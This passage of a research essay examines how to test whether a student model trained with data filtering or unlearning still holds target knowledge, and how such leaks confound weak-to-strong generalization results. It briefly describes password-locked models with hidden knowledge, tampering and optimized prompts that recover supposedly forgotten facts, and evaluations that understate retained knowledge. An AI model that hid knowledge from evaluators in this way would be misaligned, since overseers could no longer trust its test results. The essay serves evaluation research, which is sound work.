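An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the student knows nothing, and rejects it only if the score is surprisingly high. A small test rarely produces a surprising score, so a researcher who asks fewer questions is more likely to find no knowledge. *Equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original, reverses the burden of proof:

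1. Before scoring the student, researchers fix the largest amount of knowledge that would not matter.
2. They assume that the student has at least that much.
3. They reject this assumption only if the score is so low that a student with that much knowledge would get it less than 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the limit is 5 percent of the facts. A student that knows exactly that much should score 28.75 percent. To pass a test of 157 questions, a student would have to get 35 or fewer right, but guessing alone averages 39, so a student that knew nothing would pass only about a quarter of the time. With about 1,200 questions, it would pass 90 percent of the time.

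The acceptable limit on leaked knowledge depends on the result the experiment has to support. If the student beats its weak supervisor by 12 points, for example, researchers might accept an amount of leaked knowledge that could account for one of those points. They have to choose the limit before they see the scores, because afterwards they could always pick one that the student happens to meet.

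### When guessing beats chance

A model can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone, so a model that lacks the tested knowledge may still score well above 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. When they gave three models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 percent.

The team built two cleaned sets to reduce this problem. For Robust MCQA, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without the question text, which left 868. For Verified Cloze, they removed 197 questions that depend on seeing all the options, such as those with an "all of the above" choice, and hid the options in the remaining 1,076. They then checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, adjusting for length. The table compares the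 unfiltered model with the strongly filtered one and with a version whose filter was less strict late in training.

| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | Robust MCQA | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about 25% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | about 25% |

If a model with none of this knowledge scored 25 percent on every set, the strongly filtered model would know roughly 20 percent of the facts in the full set, 13 percent in Robust MCQA and almost none in Verified Cloze.

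Much of that 13 percent may still be guesswork. The team kept every question that only one or two of the three models had guessed correctly. Their published scores imply that the best guesser, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, would get about 33.5 percent of the 868 questions right from the answer options alone, which is nearly the filtered models' score with the questions included. The filtered models are a tenth of its size and may be worse at guessing, so the comparison doesn't settle how much they know.

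Verified Cloze has a different weakness, which is that even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. The margin of error for 1,076 questions is 2.6 points, so a filtered model that scores exactly at chance (25 percent) could still have nearly a quarter of the knowledge that the test detects in the unfiltered one.

A filter might also lower scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the target subject filtered out. Both gained about 2 points on Robust MCQA, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

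Fine-tuning during a test can also raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of their questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set rose significantly, which they attribute to spurious patterns in the questions. A researcher who fine-tuned a student this way and compared its accuracy with 25 percent could mistake the effect of those patterns for leaked knowledge.

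### Two controls

Testing a reference model that lacks the target knowledge measures the floor directly, provided the model goes through the same steps as the student, including any fine-tuning. Its score also depends on luck. If the two models guess independently on 157 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 9.6 points, so the test could miss knowledge of about 13 percent of the facts. The margin is smaller if the two models tend to make the same guesses.

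Reference models are expensive to train. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining a modern language model without the unwanted data computationally infeasible and notes that evaluations rely on proxies instead. But such training is possible at moderate sizes. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining, including several models with 6.9 billion weights, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

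To find out whether the test would have detected knowledge that was there, which a reference model can't show, researchers need copies of the student with a known amount of planted knowledge. That knowledge should be hidden so that ordinary questions don't reveal it, as in password-locked models. Researchers might make copies that know 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of the facts, and have testers examine them without knowing which is which. If the tests reliably detect 5 percent but miss 2 percent, a null result on the real student is evidence that it knows less than 5 percent of the facts, but it could still know 2 percent.

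Each amount of planted knowledge needs to be tested in several copies of the model, because even if the tests detect the knowledge in 20 copies out of 20, the true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent. Inserting documents late in pretraining, as Banaei and colleagues did, would imitate a leak more closely than planting the facts by fine-tuning.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used both kinds of control to evaluate tests for unlearning. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model on facts about some of the TOFU authors, in forms that included biographies, questions and paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then used the AUC to measure how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups.

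The AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The highest was for the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers. ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the right one, had an AUC of 0.79. So if a tester picked at random one model with the facts and one without, the one without would get the higher ROUGE score about one time in five. One reason is that an answer can match much of the expected wording but get the fact wrong.

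Since the models in the first group had trained on all the target facts, these results don't show how well the measures would detect a small leak. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of check to models that process images as well as text.

### Do the tests fail together?

Researchers might run four tests on a student, such as a probe, a set of prompts, fine-tuning on some of the facts and a measurement of relearning speed, and find nothing each time. How much more the four null results prove than a single one depends on whether the tests miss the same knowledge.

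Suppose that the chance of a leak was 50 percent before testing, that each test misses a leak 40 percent of the time, and that none gives false alarms. After one null result, the probability of a leak is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 percent

If the tests fail independently, the probability that all four miss a leak is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. Four null results then reduce the probability of a leak to 2.5 percent.

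Now suppose that a quarter of leaks are in a form that none of the four tests can reach, such as facts that the student can recall only after the exact wording of a long passage. Each test misses 20 percent of the other leaks, independently of the rest. Each still misses 40 percent of leaks overall, but the chance that all four miss is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2⁴ = 25.1 percent

Four null results now leave a 20 percent probability of a leak, eight times the earlier figure. In this example, they lower the probability only about as much as one and a half independent null results would. Fifty more null results from tests with the same blind spot would still leave it at 20 percent.

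Most of the evidence on whether real tests overlap comes from unlearned models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied 11 ways of drawing out knowledge to 65 such models and found that three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation in success. If the 11 had varied independently and equally, three factors would explain only about 27 percent. But some agreement should be expected, because all the tests will recover less from a model that retains less knowledge. The Bayesian calculation depends on whether the tests miss the same knowledge when it is present, and the 89 percent figure can't separate that from differences in how much the models retain.

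Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared a measure based on a model's weights with the results of relearning. Their measure starts from how sensitive the model's loss on the target text is to each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂weightᵢ)²

They measured how much F changed during unlearning, relative to its original size. They then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the target subject and recorded how much accuracy each regained. Models with a larger change in F tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). With only 11 models, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

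The individual results show why both measurements are useful. Three models regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. Another three regained at most about one point because unlearning had badly damaged them, including their ability to handle unrelated text. The remaining five regained between 6 and 30 points. A tester who measured only the accuracy regained would have found the same null result in six models and couldn't have told which were barely changed and which were badly damaged.

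The two kinds of measurement did not agree on whether unlearning affected the target subject more than neighbouring subjects that the model was supposed to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou checked this across 12 methods, and the results from the weights and from test scores had a correlation of −0.13.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, also found that some tests agree more closely than others. Across 12 unlearning methods, a model's resistance to specially optimized prompts was closer to its resistance to retraining on the target subject than to its resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A tester who has already tried retraining on the target subject may therefore learn more from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks than from more prompts.

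Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is another useful test, because it can't teach the model anything. In one experiment by Fan and colleagues, rounding raised an unlearned model's score on questions about supposedly forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100. With the same unlearning method, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 28 percent after rounding.

### Criticism of the benchmarks

Researchers developed many of these tests on unlearning benchmarks, which usually have one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence of removal. They wrote a simple filter for TOFU that searches each question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten and refuses to respond if it finds one. It refused at least 99.7 percent of the questions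 about those authors and let through every correct answer about the others. The filter did not change the model's weights, which still held all the facts.

They also made harmless changes to the questions. When they asked about a forgotten author and a retained author in the same prompt, one unlearned model refused to answer either part and another answered both. In multiple-choice questions on permitted subjects, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", which should make no difference to a model that knows the right answer. Accuracy fell by 28 percent in a model unlearned with RMU, while the original model generally improved slightly. Some of the RMU model's low score on hazardous questions may therefore be a reaction to certain words.

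Later work found that the answer format can change the conclusion. Fan and colleagues compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the unwanted text. Both methods brought multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology close to chance. When the models answered in their own words, 16 percent of the RMU model's answers contained the correct information, compared with 2 percent for the NPO model and 70 percent for the original. But the NPO model's low score partly reflects damage to its writing, and in one example it repeated the same string of characters.

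Feng and colleagues found an even larger effect of format. With an optimized prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when it had to choose a letter and 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. They conclude that current tests can understate as well as overstate how much knowledge was removed. For example, a 100-token prompt can hold roughly 1,500 bits, which they estimate is about enough to encode the answers that such a prompt appeared to elicit from the model. But this doesn't show that the prompt did encode the answers, and the testers whose work they criticize had optimized it on fewer than ten questions.

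Some of these problems don't arise with a student trained on filtered data, because nobody has trained it to avoid certain words or fail certain questions. But its score can still depend on the answer format, and patterns in the questions can raise the score.

The benchmarks' developers had anticipated some of the criticism. The paper that introduced WMDP warns that using it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", a line that Thaker and colleagues quote. Three of TOFU's five authors also helped write the paper by Feng and colleagues, and three helped write *OpenUnlearning*. *OpenUnlearning* partly answers the criticism by comparing models with and without the target facts to identify which measures track knowledge. So far, Dorna and colleagues have made this comparison only for facts about invented authors and with a single small model.

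## How does undetected knowledge confound weak-to-strong claims?

No test can rule out every small leak, so researchers also need to know how much a leak could change the result of a weak-to-strong experiment.

Suppose that on questions that were not in the student's pretraining data, the weak supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 62 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student recovers 2 points of a 20-point gap, a PGR of 10 percent. Now suppose that 30 percent of the test questions leaked into the pretraining data. On those, the student scores 95 percent and the ceiling model 100 percent, while the supervisor still scores 60 percent.

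| Questions | Share of test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 60 | 62 | 80 | 10% |
| Leaked | 30% | 60 | 95 | 100 | 88% |
| All | 100% | 60 | 71.9 | 86 | 46% |

Weak supervision recovered a tenth of the gap on questions the student had not seen, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would report that it recovered nearly half.

The overall PGR is a weighted average of the PGRs for the two groups. Each group's weight is its share of the test multiplied by its gap between supervisor and ceiling, which gives 0.7 × 20 = 14 for the clean questions and 0.3 × 40 = 12 for the leaked ones:

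PGR = (14 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.875) / (14 + 12) = 0.46

The leaked questions make up 30 percent of the test but 46 percent of the gap, because the ceiling model does so well on them.

Smaller leaks still matter when the true PGR is low. A student that scores at chance on 157 four-option questions could still know 9 percent of the facts. If 9 percent of the test questions in this example had leaked, the measured PGR would be 23 percent, more than twice the true figure. Leaks matter much less when weak supervision works well. If the PGR on the clean questions is 80 percent, even the 30 percent leak raises the measured PGR to only 83 percent.

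The effect is easier to bound in points. Recall can raise the student's score on leaked questions from 62 to 100 at most, so a 9 percent leak can add no more than 0.09 × 38, or 3.4 points, to its overall score. That could explain all of a 3-point lead over the supervisor but only part of a 12-point lead. However, this limit covers only the leaked questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some test questions can also raise scores on the others.

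### Leaks that lower the PGR

A student may learn to copy the supervisor's labels instead of giving answers it has memorized. Suppose the student in the example scores 62 on both the leaked and the clean questions, and so 62 overall. The ceiling is still 86, because correct labels allow the ceiling model to use what it memorized. The PGR falls to 2/26, or about 8 percent, which is lower than it would be without the leak.

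Weak labels sometimes override a model's existing knowledge. Burns and colleagues had included chess games in pretraining, so their models could solve some chess puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor, some students solved fewer puzzles than they had before.

In another experiment, the team made the supervisor's labels very easy to copy by adding a remark to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is incorrect." The average PGR was 0.2 percent, compared with about 20 percent on the original questions. With the added confidence term, it was about 5 percent, compared with about 80 percent. The students had the same pretrained knowledge in both versions, so a low PGR is not evidence that a student lacks the target knowledge.

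The supervisor may also have been trained on the leaked text. In the GPT-4 experiments, supervisors and students had the same pretraining dataset. If the supervisor in the example scored 90 on the leaked questions instead of 60, the overall PGR would be 17 percent instead of 46. Leakage therefore inflates the PGR most when the student has memorized the leaked answers and the supervisor has not.

### What the student could do before training

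The PGR formula leaves out the student's score before training on weak labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report this score along with the others in *Trust Functions*. They used small models to label five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and everyday situations, and trained larger models from the same family on the labels. The table gives average accuracy for the largest student in each family, with PGRs calculated from those figures.

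| | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student after weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Ceiling | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| PGR before training | 81% | 78% |
| PGR after weak labels | 83% | 97% |

The OLMo student's final PGR of 83 percent looks like a success for weak supervision, but the student had closed 81 percent of the gap before it saw a single weak label. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the student's own starting point:

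recovery = (student after − student before) / (ceiling − student before)

By this measure, the weak labels achieved 12 percent of what correct labels could for the OLMo student and 87 percent for the Qwen student.

Unlike Burns and colleagues, the team did not first fine-tune these supervisors on correct labels, which widens the gaps. But fine-tuning them would not have changed the result much. The Qwen supervisor would have scored 61.9 percent, and the untrained student would still have closed 70 percent of the remaining gap.

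A high score before training doesn't show whether the student memorized the answers or worked them out. All five question sets are public, and Burns and colleagues had already suspected one of them, SciQ, of leakage. A low score is also hard to interpret. Every model in *Trust Functions* scored 0.0 percent on chess puzzles before training, but the models may just not have given their moves in the required form.

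The ceiling can cause a different error, because the ceiling model may learn new things from the correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, for a PGR of 50 percent. If the ceiling model gained 5 of its points by learning from the correct labels, it would have scored only 75 using what it already knew. The student then recovered 10 of the 15 points that anyone could have elicited, or 67 percent.

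Using multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the smallest OLMo model on its own labels, which could not contain any fact the model lacked. Its accuracy rose from 43.1 to 49.0 percent. Training it on correct labels instead raised accuracy to 49.6 percent, so nearly all the benefit of correct labels must have come from something other than new facts, perhaps practice with the question format. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 52.6 to 59.2 percent with its own labels and to 61.9 percent with correct ones, so correct labels may have taught that model a little more.

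The ceiling is also not always the highest score a student can reach. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations which of its labels were right, then kept only the most trustworthy labels. In one of eight pairings, the student trained on these labels beat the ceiling model by a statistically significant margin. Its PGR was therefore above 100 percent, even though it saw no ground-truth labels for the target questions.

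### Three explanations for a gain

If a student surpasses its supervisor, at least three things could be responsible, and each predicts a different result when developers withhold knowledge:

- **Recalled answers.** The student met the answers or close paraphrases of them in pretraining, and training on weak labels leads it to repeat them. The gain should disappear once developers remove those documents.
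- **Drawn-out competence.** The student can work out answers it has never seen, and the weak labels show it which task to perform. The gain should survive the removal of the answers, but shrink if developers also remove the text from which the student learned the ability.
- **Averaged-out errors.** The supervisor's mistakes are scattered, and a student that learns one general pattern from many labels does not reproduce them all. The gain should survive the removal of the answers, provided the student can still recognize which questions are alike.

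Under the third explanation, the student doesn't need to know the answers. Suppose 15 training questions look alike to the student and have the same correct answer, and each weak label is independently right 70 percent of the time. A student that gives all 15 the majority answer will be right 95 percent of the time. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on all 15, taking the majority doesn't help.

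Burns and colleagues demonstrated both cases with SciQ questions. They took a model's activations for each question, trained supervisors on only some of the activations, and trained a student on all of them using the supervisor's labels. The student could copy such a supervisor exactly and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than those labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student averaged out the added errors but kept the supervisor's own, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without them.

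The mistakes of a real supervisor fall somewhere between these extremes. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. They may have known the right answers, or the mistakes may have looked more random to them, and this result is consistent with either explanation. But on some language tasks, prompting the largest students with just five weakly labelled examples worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Five labels are too few for much averaging, so this counts against averaging as the main explanation for those students.

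### Correcting mistakes that are not random

When a weak model mislabels a question, it usually gives the same wrong label every time. For this reason, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reject the usual theories of random label noise. They explain weak-to-strong generalization through similar examples. Suppose a student gives the same answer to a text and its paraphrases. If the supervisor mislabels the text but labels most of the paraphrases correctly, the student can't reproduce the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

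Lang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the student's error. In the simplest case, where the student always treats paraphrases alike, the limit for examples with the same correct answer is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, D is the share of weak labels the student does not reproduce, and c measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If c is 0.8, a large group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has paraphrases among at least 40 percent of the wrongly labelled ones. With α at 20 percent and D at 15 percent, the student's error is at most 11 percent, well below the supervisor's.

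They tested the idea on film reviews with an extremely weak supervisor, a rule based on two words. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained language model. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong on 11 percent and the student on 4 percent. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33 percent and the student on 35 percent. The student's figures are the worst of five runs. The measured value of c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected the supervisor only where the examples were closely connected, as the theory predicts.

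This student needed embeddings that place texts with similar meanings close together, which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. It did not need to have read any of the reviews before. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly without improving on it. Error correction of this kind therefore also depends on competence, but more on a general understanding of language than on skill at the task. A filter that removed every film review from pretraining might leave most of that understanding intact.

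### Gains without any pretraining

Some theories even describe students that know nothing at the start. For example, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data and penalises large coefficients to keep the formula from following random noise too closely. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, its coefficients are too noisy. A student with its own penalty shrinks those coefficients and can end up closer to the truth.

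For example, let the squared true coefficients add up to 1, and let noise in the supervisor's estimates contribute an expected squared error of 0.5. A student that multiplies every estimate by 2/3 loses some of the true signal but more of the noise. Its expected error is

(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 0.5 = 0.33

The student has no prior knowledge of the task and no correct labels, yet it beats its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani prove that this can happen only when the supervisor's penalty is below the best value.

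They also describe a result by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) on students whose first layer keeps its random weights while training changes only the second. Such a student can surpass its supervisor if it has many more units and stops training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small image-processing networks when data are plentiful. The student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement.

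Large language models show the same decline. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping at a point chosen using only weak labels. A researcher who uses correct answers to decide when to stop therefore gives the student an advantage it couldn't have with a real superhuman system. Because this leak doesn't come from pretraining, removing documents from the pretraining data would not prevent it.

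Correct answers could have entered Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiment in a similar way. Before weak supervision, they trained some students to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the team acknowledged that the replies might leak good answers much as pretraining does.

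### Students that never saw a label

The vision experiment by Burns and colleagues is the best existing evidence that recall is not the only reason a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor. Both students surpassed their supervisor, AlexNet, with PGRs of about 58 and 42 percent. Their pretraining had included no category labels, so they could not have recalled the right category for a photograph.

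The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from competence and how much from averaging. The photographs fall into 1,000 categories, so there were about 40 of the 40,000 training labels per category. If AlexNet's mistakes on pictures of teapots are scattered over many other categories, "teapot" will still be the most common label for those pictures, and a student that recognizes them as alike can learn it. AlexNet's mistakes on similar breeds of dog are probably less scattered, so averaging would help less there. Another test could train the same students on equally accurate labels with the errors placed at random. If they improved much more, AlexNet's errors must be partly systematic, and averaging alone would be a less likely explanation for the original gain.

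It is also unclear why the more capable student had the lower PGR. The team trained that student's classifier for 5 passes over the labels and the other student's for 20. Longer training can lead a student to copy more of its supervisor's mistakes, so the two PGRs aren't strictly comparable.

A language model can't easily be pretrained in a similar way, because text often states the answer to a question directly, while a photograph doesn't come with its category written on it. Even the photographs reflected some human guidance, because the students had learned from ImageNet, whose makers chose pictures to show particular kinds of object.

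### Gains that appear during pretraining

Yao and colleagues used successive snapshots of Pythia and OLMo as students. The earliest snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and later ones succeeded. Averaging out the supervisor's errors is therefore not a sufficient explanation in their setting, because every snapshot of a given model trained on labels from the same supervisor and so had the same errors to average. The snapshots differed in how well they could represent the examples.

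But pretraining adds answers, demonstrations and competence all at once. A snapshot trained on twice as much text has been exposed to more discussions of helpful and harmful replies, and is also better at understanding language. We can't tell from the order of the snapshots which of these made the difference. The Pythia students are unlikely to have memorized the labels, because Pythia's pretraining text dates from 2020 and the two preference datasets from 2022. But that text certainly included people judging other people's answers.

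Yao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the snapshots using correct labels. On the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90 percent of the variation in the Pythia students' weak-to-strong scores, and it predicted those scores better than the snapshots' pretraining loss did. Each student was itself a linear layer on a frozen network, so it differed from the probe mainly in learning from weak labels. The two scores would be closely related whatever the source of the knowledge, so their relationship is not strong evidence that weak supervision draws out knowledge that is already easy to read from the activations.

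The same paper contains a theory of why pretraining is necessary. Each task corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the student has to find that direction. On the hard tasks the theory covers, a random starting point gives almost no information about which way to move, so a student that starts at random fails even with correct labels. A pretrained student starts closer to the target, and training on weak labels can bring it closer still, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. Yao and colleagues could prove this only for starting points within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the type of network unit, but in simulations the training worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

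This is compatible with the theories in which a student with random weights surpasses its supervisor, because those theories concern easier tasks or different networks. Together, the results show that a student can surpass its supervisor without prior knowledge on some tasks but not on others. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of task it was therefore can't use the gain to infer how much the student already knew.

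### Theories that assume prior knowledge

Awano and Suzuki also represent a task as a direction, but they specify more exactly what the student knows. It has learned which small part of the space contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. In their simulation, the full space had 1,024 dimensions and the known part had 128. A random direction in the known part typically has a correlation of about 0.09 with the target, versus 0.03 in the full space. With this small advantage, parts of the network with a good enough start reached a correlation of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps of training on the supervisor's outputs.

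The weakly supervised student also kept what it knew about a second task. When the researchers instead trained the student directly on correct outputs, it had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps and had lost much of its knowledge of the second task. The comparison is biased toward weak supervision, because the weakly supervised student trained mostly on inputs from the relevant part of the space, while the other trained on inputs from the whole space.

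However, the theorem does not explain a positive PGR. The supervisor in this theory is a specialist that already knows the target direction almost exactly, and its remaining errors limit how close the student can get to that direction. The student surpasses the supervisor by learning the speciality while keeping abilities that the supervisor never had. PGR is usually measured on the speciality alone, so it would not capture this advantage.

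Moniri and Hassani describe two further ways prior knowledge can help. In one, pretraining has given the student a rough idea of the target direction, so its penalty shrinks the relevant coefficients less than the others. This student can surpass even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between the student's idea and the true direction, so if withholding documents halved that correlation, the benefit would fall to a quarter.

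In the other, a task has an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both vocabulary and logical reasoning. The supervisor can learn the vocabulary but not the reasoning. The student learned to reason in pretraining and keeps that ability while learning the vocabulary from the supervisor's labels. The proof covers only one training step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

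All these theories represent prior knowledge as a direction, a region or a starting point, so they don't distinguish a student that has seen the answers in training from one that has learned a general skill. The experiments on pretrained language models have the same limitation, and the vision experiment rules out recalled labels only for photographs.

### The comparison that would decide

None of these studies trained a filtered or unlearned student on weak labels. To find out how much of a student's gain depends on the target knowledge, researchers would have to compare versions of that student that differ only in how much of the knowledge their pretraining data contained.

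*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) counts weak-to-strong generalization as non-trivial only if prior knowledge and weak labels together lead to the right answers as data accumulate, while neither would do so alone. In the paper's mathematical setting, ordinary training on weak labels fails this criterion because the supervisor's bias never disappears. To apply this criterion, an experiment should include two controls, the student before training, which has only its prior knowledge, and a student with no relevant prior knowledge that trains on the same weak labels.

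The researchers would pretrain several versions of a model from the same starting weights, including a different share of the documents on the target task in each version's training data. They would replace the omitted documents with unrelated text of the same length, then train each version on the same labels from one supervisor. The table gives invented results for a supervisor that scores 60 percent.

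| Target documents kept | Before training | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68 | 72 | 84 | 50% |
| 10% | 63 | 69 | 80 | 45% |
| 1% | 58 | 66 | 76 | 38% |
| None | 58 | 66 | 76 | 38% |

The student leads its supervisor by 12 points when trained on all the target documents and by 6 when trained on none of them. Half of the lead therefore depended on those documents. The performance gap recovered (PGR) falls by only a quarter because the ceiling falls too, so researchers should report all the scores, not just the PGR.

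Researchers can use the rows for small doses to estimate the effect of undetected leaks. In this example, adding back 1 percent of the documents makes no difference. If the filter missed no more than that, and the missed documents resemble the ones added back, the leak can't explain the remaining 6 points. The researchers would need several runs at each dose to support this claim, since chance alone could hide or produce a difference of a few points.

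Pretraining a model many times takes a lot of compute. The experiment could instead start from one filtered model and add different doses near the end of pretraining, much as Banaei and colleagues did. Documents may affect a model more when they appear late in pretraining than when they appear early, so this version would probably exaggerate the effect of a leak, which would make a finding of no effect more convincing.

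The choice of target matters as much as the doses. If the target is a set of independent facts, such as invented birthdays, any gain on new people must come from leaked knowledge. Such a target can detect a leak but can't measure competence, so a better target is a task whose answers the student can work out.

Chess is a good candidate because move notation is easy to find and remove. Researchers could keep the rules and many random legal games in the training data, which would teach the student how the pieces move without demonstrating good play. They could then restore games by strong players for one set of students and solutions to the test puzzles for another. If only the solutions increased the student's lead over its supervisor, recall would be the likely reason. If the games increased it as well, demonstrations must also contribute. If a lead remained without either, it would have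 to come from averaging or from ability the student developed without seeing good play. A student that had read no chess could help separate those two explanations.

Students made by unlearning would be cheaper than students trained on filtered data, but less suitable. Retraining an unlearned model on some of the facts it forgot can bring back others, and training on weak labels in the target subject is a form of this retraining, because many of the labels are correct. An unlearned student might therefore recover its old knowledge during the experiment and surpass its supervisor by recalling it, even if every earlier test had indicated that the knowledge was missing.
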